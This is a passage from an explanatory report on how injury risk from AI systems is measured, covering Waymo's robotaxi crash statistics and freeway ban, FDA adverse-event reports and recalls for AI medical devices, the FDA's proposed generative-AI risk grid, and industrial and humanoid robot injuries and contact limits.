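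Also in May, Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. A suspension narrows the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the cars may operate, and takes effect at once even if engineers don't yet understand the fault. A software update lets the cars keep operating in the same conditions, but it must be shown to work in them. Waymo had resumed freeway rides by September, when it extended them to Austin.

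In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions in the spring and despite an earlier restriction.

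CBS News also quotes Waymo's reply that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". Avride's record is worse by that measure, with 16 collisions and an injury. But construction workers are on foot, and a car on a freeway at 55 mph has more than ten times the kinetic energy that the Waymo in Santa Monica had before it braked. A car at that speed would probably kill a worker it hit, so a regulator has good reason to act on the hazard before anyone is hurt.

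The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that these entries are safe. Medical-device makers distinguish the probability of a hazardous situation (P1) from the probability that someone then gets hurt (P2). Each entry into a closed zone shows that P1 is not negligible, but P2 remains almost unknown. If cars had entered ten such zones without injuring anyone, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as one in four, because at that rate ten harmless entries in a row would occur about 6% of the time.

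The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, the company continues to test on California's freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The tests will show how the software behaves in the construction zones the cars happen to encounter, if Waymo also counts the times a specialist had to take over.

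## Injury reports for medical devices and robots

Few medical devices or factory robots leave a second-by-second record like the one from the Tempe crash. Regulators usually learn of an injury when a hospital, manufacturer or employer reports it. A report can be the first sign of a hazard no analyst foresaw, but on its own it rarely establishes what caused the injury or how often such injuries happen.

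### How a report reaches the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes reports about them in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and can add a follow-up after examining the device. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

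Suppose a nurse finds a patient unconscious with low blood sugar while an insulin pump is running. The hospital doesn't know whether the pump gave too much insulin or the patient skipped dinner, but it has to report the event if the pump may have contributed. The manufacturer may never get the pump back to examine. The FDA therefore cautions in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that a report does not necessarily show that the device caused or contributed to the event. Under the FDA's rules, a company that files a report can still deny that its device was to blame.

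The number of reports is not a rate either. It is roughly a product of four quantities:

reports = uses × events per use × share of events reported × reports per event.

The number of reports about a device in the FDA's MAUDE database depends on how much the device is used, how often it malfunctions or harms someone, what share of those events is reported, and how many reports each reported event produces. Only the rate of malfunctions and harm measures how dangerous the device is, and MAUDE contains no figures for use or for the share of events reported. The number of reports per event can be above or below one, because a patient and a manufacturer may both report the same injury, while a manufacturer with permission to file summaries may cover many malfunctions in one report. The FDA warns against using the data to calculate event rates, follow them over time or compare devices. Severity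 is uncertain too, because reporters sometimes file an event in which the patient died as an injury or a malfunction.

The database also has no field for whether a machine-learning function was running when the problem occurred, though it has fields for the brand, the type of problem and the patient's age.

### TruDi: eight reports before, at least 100 after

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

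Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

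Both stroke patients have sued. One claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order keeps some evidence confidential.

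The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so the two strokes are weaker evidence against the AI than they would be if the surgeons had been different. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. If it was the share of structures the software labelled correctly, the danger would depend on whether the errors were near an artery or in a part of the nose where a mistake would be harmless.

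Reports rose from eight in three years, about 2.7 a year, to 100 in four years, or 25 a year, which is more than nine times the earlier rate. But if surgeons performed four times as many operations with TruDi each year, and hospitals became 2.4 times as likely to report a problem, those two changes would account for the whole increase.

A similar calculation for the injuries treats the reports as 11 independent events, one before the change and ten after. If surgeons used TruDi equally often in both periods, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If they used it four times as often each year after the change, such a split would arise by chance nearly half the time. The reports do not include the number of operations, so it is unclear whether the increase in injuries reflects anything beyond greater use and chance.

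The other explanations need evidence of their own:

| Possible reason for more reports | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Surgeons used TruDi more | The number of operations per month with each software version |
| People became more willing to report | Reports over the same years for navigation systems without AI, and a check of hospital records for unreported injuries |
| Several people reported the same event | Matching of reports by date, hospital and serial number |
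| Surgeons took on harder cases, or less experienced surgeons began using the system | Each patient's anatomy and earlier operations, and each surgeon's experience |
| Acclarent changed something else | A full history of hardware and software changes |
| The AI gave wrong information | Recordings of what the screen showed, compared with the instrument's true position |

The last row matters even if the injury rate rose. A navigation system has to align a scan with the patient's head and then track the instruments, and an error in either step can make the screen show an instrument in the wrong place. Acclarent said the learned software identifies anatomy and plans paths. Engineers could replay an operation's data with the learned functions switched off to see whether the error remains.

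Researchers could also compare hospitals that installed the new software at different times. If a serious injury occurs once in 1,000 operations (an invented figure) and the new software doubles that rate, they would need roughly 23,500 operations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By reviewing the recordings, they could find a dangerous software error from a single case.

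Until someone does this work, it is reasonable to treat the reports as grounds for an urgent investigation, but not as evidence that AI injured ten people. The possible harm includes stroke, so the FDA and the manufacturer don't need to wait for a reliable rate before examining the software.

### Heart monitors: 16 reports and one confirmed miss

Medtronic sells small heart monitors that doctors implant under the skin. Its AI checks possible abnormal rhythms and pauses to filter out false alerts. The FDA received at least 16 reports claiming that the monitors had failed to recognise a real abnormal rhythm or pause, though none mentioned an injury.

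Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found that the device missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. If Medtronic is right, counting each report as an AI error would overstate the number of errors sixteenfold. But Medtronic reviewed its own product and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so its conclusion needs an independent check.

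The review also sorts the episodes by cause, which is separate from how dangerous they are. If the monitor detects a long pause but the doctor's screen doesn't show it, the patient goes untreated, just as if the AI had missed the pause. The two errors are equally severe, but an engineer would repair the display in the first case and the model in the second.

Reports could also greatly undercount this kind of error. A surgeon will usually notice a punctured artery, but a patient whose monitor misses a pause may feel nothing, and the doctor sees no alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 1,000 possible events, of which 100 are real. A filter that removes 90% of the false ones and keeps 99% of the real ones leaves 90 false alerts and discards one real event. Doctors would notice that they had 810 fewer alerts to read, but someone would have to review the rejected recordings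 to find the discarded event.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern problems such as a broken cable or a cracked case, or the person who filed the report may not have known that software was involved.

### What recalls add

Recalls are checked more carefully than reports, because a manufacturer or the FDA has decided that a product needs correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, so a single problem could count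 several times.

Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. Physical hazards accounted for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13. These categories describe what the device did wrong but not the cause, which for a measurement error could be a faulty sensor or a learned model.

The study's most quoted result is that 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. This is a share of recalls, not of all AI devices, of which only 3.4% had a recall within a year and 8.2% within five years. Lee and colleagues describe the 43% as about double the rate for all devices that entered the market by the same route, known as 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients.

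The rate for ordinary devices came from an earlier study covering 2008 to 2017, not from a comparison group followed over the same years as the AI devices. The different periods could explain much of the gap between the two rates. Many AI devices are new, so only their early recalls have had time to happen. If a device's recalls came at a steady pace, its first year would contain half of the recalls from its first two years, but only a tenth of those from its first ten. A fair comparison would match each AI device with an ordinary device of the same type and age, and follow both for the same time.

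Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They acknowledge that they relied on public validation reports, had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022 and left out software updates not labelled as recalls. They could therefore have missed many repairs to learned models, which manufacturers can often correct with an update.

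A later study gives weaker support for the link with validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. Much of that difference disappeared after they adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a performance study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

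The type of product made a clearer difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI. Among recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device, ahead of software and output problems. A model that is accurate in the laboratory can still contribute to an injury if staff misunderstand its output.

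### Recall classes as a ranking

The FDA assigns each recall a class that indicates how dangerous the product is:

| Recall class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| II | Possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Not likely to harm anyone's health |

A committee of FDA scientists first evaluates the health hazard. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces the regulation, which requires the committee to assess how serious the hazard is for the people at risk, how likely it is to occur and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be. The committee also considers whether injuries have already happened and whether some groups, such as children or surgical patients, are at greater risk.

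The classes thus combine severity and likelihood, as an ISO 14971 risk matrix does, but with words instead of numbers. "Reasonable" and "remote" have no fixed boundaries, so the committee can act when it has injury reports but no count of uses. However, two committees could put the same fault in different classes. Class II also covers very different dangers, and could include both an insulin pump that gives many patients a brief spell of low blood sugar and one that kills a patient once in many millions of uses.

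Using the recall class as a severity score would be a mistake, because the class already accounts for likelihood. The *Food Safety Hazard Table*, a template for ranking food hazards, makes this mistake by adding a likelihood score to a severity score based on the recall class. A remote chance of death therefore loses points twice for being unlikely.

Lee and colleagues counted recalls without weighting them by class, so their total of 182 could include both deadly faults and labelling mistakes. To rank AI devices by danger, a researcher would need to know the class of each recall, how many patients used the product and the committee's reasons.

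### The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI

Generative AI produces text or other content, often in response to open-ended questions. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it should evaluate devices that use this technology. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

The FDA proposes to place each function on a grid. One axis covers what the function does, in four levels: giving general information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

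Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists examples from the FDA's paper. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain and advice on adjusting a background insulin dose both rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

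The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a chatbot that tells a patient to double an insulin dose is directing an action even if it adds "talk to your doctor". A function for patients may rank higher than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The agency would look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts about diabetes can end with a recommended dose. It would also count excessive caution as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

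In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that harm becomes more probable as human oversight decreases. But oversight accounts for only part of that probability, because it affects the chance that someone catches a wrong dose, not how often the model produces one. The grid is closer to the US military's software scheme, which ranks a function by how much control it has and the worst accident it could cause.

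The FDA would address the frequency of errors separately, by requiring tests in proportion to the risk. It suggests testing the finished product on standard sets of cases, including emergencies and attempts to push it beyond its intended use. Clinical checks could follow, for example by running the software on real patients' data without showing its answers to the staff. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Nor does the agency explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes, where Class III is the highest risk. (Recall classes run the other way, with Class I the most serious.)

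The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, strongly favours this and argues that monitoring can catch failures that no study before release could predict. The argument is sound only if the monitoring is much better than MAUDE. One of the FDA's suggestions is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, which would supply the number of uses that MAUDE lacks. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A chatbot that gives a million answers a year could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous ones, so the sample would have to be larger for advice that could kill.

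Someone at the FDA would also have to read the results. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI scientists lost around 15 in early 2025. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

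### Injuries from industrial robots

Factories have used robots for decades, mostly ones that repeat programmed movements without a learned model. Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. In 78% of these deaths a robot struck the worker, and 83% involved a stationary robot. Many of the workers were doing maintenance when the robot moved under its own power.

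*Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined the reports that US employers must file when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. It found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs.

These records help in judging severity because they show which injuries a given type of robot tends to cause. They are a poor guide to how likely a robot that works beside people is to injure someone. Most industrial robots have operated behind fences, so the people at risk were mainly those who went inside to repair or adjust the robots. The records also don't include how many hours people spent within a robot's reach.

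A death in South Korea in November 2023 looks more like a perception error. A robot that handled boxes of peppers grabbed a man who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Press reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. If so, it may have had a performance limitation, but a robot without AI could make the same mistake if it used a simple sensor that detects any object in a certain place.

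### How hard a robot may touch a person

Engineers can measure the severity of contact with a robot without waiting for injuries. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a specification that sets contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 it added these limits to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. There are separate limits for force, in newtons (N), and for pressure, the force on each square centimetre of skin.

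| Body region | Force when trapped (N) | Pressure when trapped (N/cm²) | Force in a brief impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | No value given |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220 to 250 | 440 |

Both force and pressure must be measured. A padded robot arm that pushes on the chest with 100 N over 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 N/cm². With the same force, a metal edge half a square centimetre in area exerts 200 N/cm², which is above the limit. The limits are higher for a brief impact because the person can recoil, whereas a hand caught between the robot and a table cannot move away.

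The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 centimetres square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and raised the pressure until the participant said it was beginning to hurt. For each point, ISO set the limit at the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of published research on minor injuries such as bruises.

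To convert a limit into a speed, ISO models each body region as a mass behind a spring. The chest is a 40-kilogram mass, and its spring needs 25 N for each millimetre of compression, or 25,000 N per metre. The energy that compresses this spring until the force reaches 280 N is

E = F² / (2k) = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules.

If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the combined mass for the collision is

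μ = 1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 kilograms,

and the highest permissible speed is

v = √(2E / μ) ≈ 0.63 metres per second,

about half of walking pace. An engineer would then check the result by having the robot hit an instrument with a similar spring and a pressure-sensitive film.

A robot that stays below these limits is unlikely to injure a healthy adult even if its camera model fails to detect anyone, so the limit on severity does not depend on the model's error rate. But the limits make the robot slow, and they assume blunt contact, whereas a robot holding a knife can cause a serious wound with very little force.

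The limits are also less useful for ranking serious injuries because they mark the onset of pain or bruising. A force three times the limit is clearly too high, but the table does not show whether it would leave a bruise or break a rib. The Mainz participants did not include children, whose bones and skin differ from an adult's and whose heads may be level with a robot's hands.

### Humanoid robots

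In 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child. Reports said that a person was operating the robot remotely, so an AI error may not have been the cause. The operator may not have seen the child or may have pressed the wrong control, or a connection delay may have made the command arrive late. Software could still have contributed, because an operator typically gives a general command, such as to step or turn, and the robot's controller works out how to move each joint. The controller could kick someone by swinging a leg out to keep the robot balanced.

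To find out why the robot kicked the child, investigators would need the operator's commands, the robot's joint movements and the video that the operator saw, all with accurate times. If the operator could not see the child, the remedy is better cameras or a rule that keeps spectators away. If the controller moved the leg without a command, every robot with that software may have the same fault. Whatever the cause, the manufacturer should rate the severity of the kick by the force that the leg can deliver to a child.

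Humanoid robots in factories have so far provided little evidence about injuries. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, a US manufacturer, has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation with its Digit robots. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the injury rate could be as high as one per 22,000 hours or so, at 95% confidence. Earlier Digit models had to operate behind barriers, so those hours would provide almost no evidence about the danger of working next to one.

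Agility designed its new model, the Digit 5, to work near people without barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Its safety depends partly on how often it fails to detect someone. Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

One reason is that a legged robot can fall. Pressing the emergency stop makes a robot arm safer, but a humanoid that loses power may collapse onto the person who pressed it. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, roughly 300 times the energy of the permissible chest impact in the example above. Only part of that energy would reach the person, but slow arms and soft padding are not enough to make such a robot safe.

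ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but does not fully address machines that must keep moving to stay upright. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their balance. Until such a standard is finished, manufacturers have to combine existing machinery standards with their own analysis of falls, and buyers have no common test for comparing the danger humanoids pose to people they could fall on.

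## Injury rates measured across vehicle fleets

Analysts measure how often a robotaxi fleet injures people by dividing the number of crashes at a given severity by the miles driven. They then estimate how much of the resulting rate could be due to chance, and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar roads.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety website. The site's figures work out to about 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury, or 0.67 per million miles. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.58 to 0.78.

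The human crash rate has to be in the same unit as the fleet's. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

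The crashes and miles used to calculate a rate must also come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to a national human rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. But the paper warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, so the similarity between the two rates means little.

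### How many miles a rare harm requires

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below r only if a fleet with that rate would rarely have been so lucky. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means one time in 20:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

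Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of that estimate. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so its total must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026.

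The calculation requires a record with no deaths, however, and OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, mentions a fatal collision involving a Waymo. The same method requires about 435 million miles if there has been one death and 578 million if there have been two, regardless of who was at fault. Reaching the target would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% better than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is better. Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far at its present pace, although a fleet with a larger advantage could prove it sooner.

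The figure of 1.09 covers deaths on all American roads, so it is not quite the right benchmark for city robotaxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. That rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles halves the required mileage to about 136 million. At the same rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has too few miles. If its cars have been in no more than one fatal crash, a comparison is now possible, because a fleet with the human rate would have so few only about 2% of the time.

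### Waymo's figures by severity

Injuries are now common enough to measure. In the latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's driverless crashes, taken from its reports to NHTSA, with human crashes from state police records, matched by location and by type of road and vehicle. Waymo says in its summary that over 56.7 million miles, its cars were in 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

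Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times as many miles. The table uses its figures to June 2026. The counts and intervals are calculated from the company's published percentages, assuming that the crashes are independent.

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
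| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The most quoted figure, a 95% reduction, therefore depends on about three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when the police report confirms that it was, and marks the status as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%. The figure was 92% in December 2025 and 94% in March 2026, but with so few crashes, that rise is not evidence that the cars were getting safer.

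Teoh and colleagues made a separate count for 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes to be at least possibly reportable. Over about 50 million miles, that gave a crash rate 68% below the human rate, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

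The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where it had driven little. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Its estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that estimate came from only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

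IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the mileage and the crash descriptions both came from the company. The wording of such descriptions can affect how a crash is classified. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read similar reports, and it recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues used three human readers and required at least two to agree, which guards against careless reading but not omissions in the text.

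### How much depends on the benchmark

The two groups of researchers disagree less about Waymo's injury crash rate than about the rate for human drivers. The table shows the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and those of Teoh and colleagues to 2024.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues |
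|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Part of the gap comes from crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, a national estimate from NHTSA, and raises the human rate to compensate, though the true share may differ from city to city. Without the correction, the Phoenix and Los Angeles benchmarks fall to 1.33 and 1.69, almost exactly what Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes also drops from 82% to 74%.

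The correction cannot explain all of the difference in San Francisco, where the benchmark is still 4.6 without it. The rest probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is better in principle, because cars that drive mostly downtown should be compared with the crash rate there rather than in quiet suburbs, but it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting.

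Comparing Waymo's full count of alleged injuries with the lower, uncorrected rates for human drivers is unfair to Waymo, since many of those injuries would never have reached a police report. Even so, Waymo's injury rate is 47% to 63% lower in the four cities. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore looks secure, but the reduction could be anything from about half to more than four-fifths.

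An average human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than matching a sober driver in a new car. According to a figure cited by Kalra and Paddock, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If the same share of serious-injury crashes did, excluding them would cut the expected number in Waymo's table from 58 to 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be 91% fewer than expected. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven vehicles and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo took part in that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

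Differences in the roads driven are harder to account for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to cause milder injuries, but nobody has human mileage by speed limit, so the effect on the comparison is unknown. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, and its cities get little snow. Its 95% figure covers only surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to use them.

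### Changing software and empty cars

Waymo pools every software version since 2020 into one rate. In response to criticism, it notes that recent miles dominate the total (more than a third come from the first half of 2026) and that researchers routinely pool different versions of older technologies such as automatic braking. It also assesses each new version before release. These are reasonable arguments for using the average as a historical record, but poor ones for relying on it to warn of new problems.

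Most recorded Waymo crashes begin with someone else's mistake, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which draws on reports of 78 recent crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they studied. If an update had doubled those 10, the total would have risen to 74, and Waymo's rate would have risen from 32% to 37% of the human rate, which is still inside the original interval. The cars could therefore become twice as likely to cause a crash without a clear change in the overall rate.

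About half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is a benefit but not evidence of good driving. Jang measured this effect across all companies. People were hurt in 66% of crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of driverless crashes. The driverless figure was 44% when the automated car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. The drop in airbag crashes shows that the cars are in fewer violent collisions, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the fall in injuries is due to the driving.

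### What companies must report

The American crash data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has applied since 2021. A company must file a report if its automated system was running within 30 seconds of a crash. Until June 2025, almost any contact or damage counted. One record, for example, describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment then set minimum damage amounts for reporting, closer to the thresholds for police reports, which are typically about $1,000. A fall in reports after that date would therefore not show that the cars had become safer.

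Companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo (including those with a supervising driver), 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's crash rate would be about the same as Waymo's if it drove a tenth as far, but 11 times as high if it drove a hundredth as far.

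The raw files contain other traps:

- Two companies may report the same crash. General Motors and Cruise both did so, and Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver and Cruise entered "remote", so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other, as Jang discovered.
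- A tow truck is a poor sign of severity. Fleets tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

Jang compares the mix of crash types for automated cars and human drivers, which doesn't require the missing mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. This method covers every company that files reports, but a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

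### Dangerous driving without a crash

In June 2026, CNN published an analysis of police reports, calls for service, city council meetings and other public records. It found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars had put people in potentially dangerous situations. The cars had run red lights, driven into oncoming traffic and come within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully, according to Scripps News. In Phoenix, a car drove onto light-rail tracks with a passenger inside, who got out unhurt. Injury rates leave out most of these events because nobody was hit.

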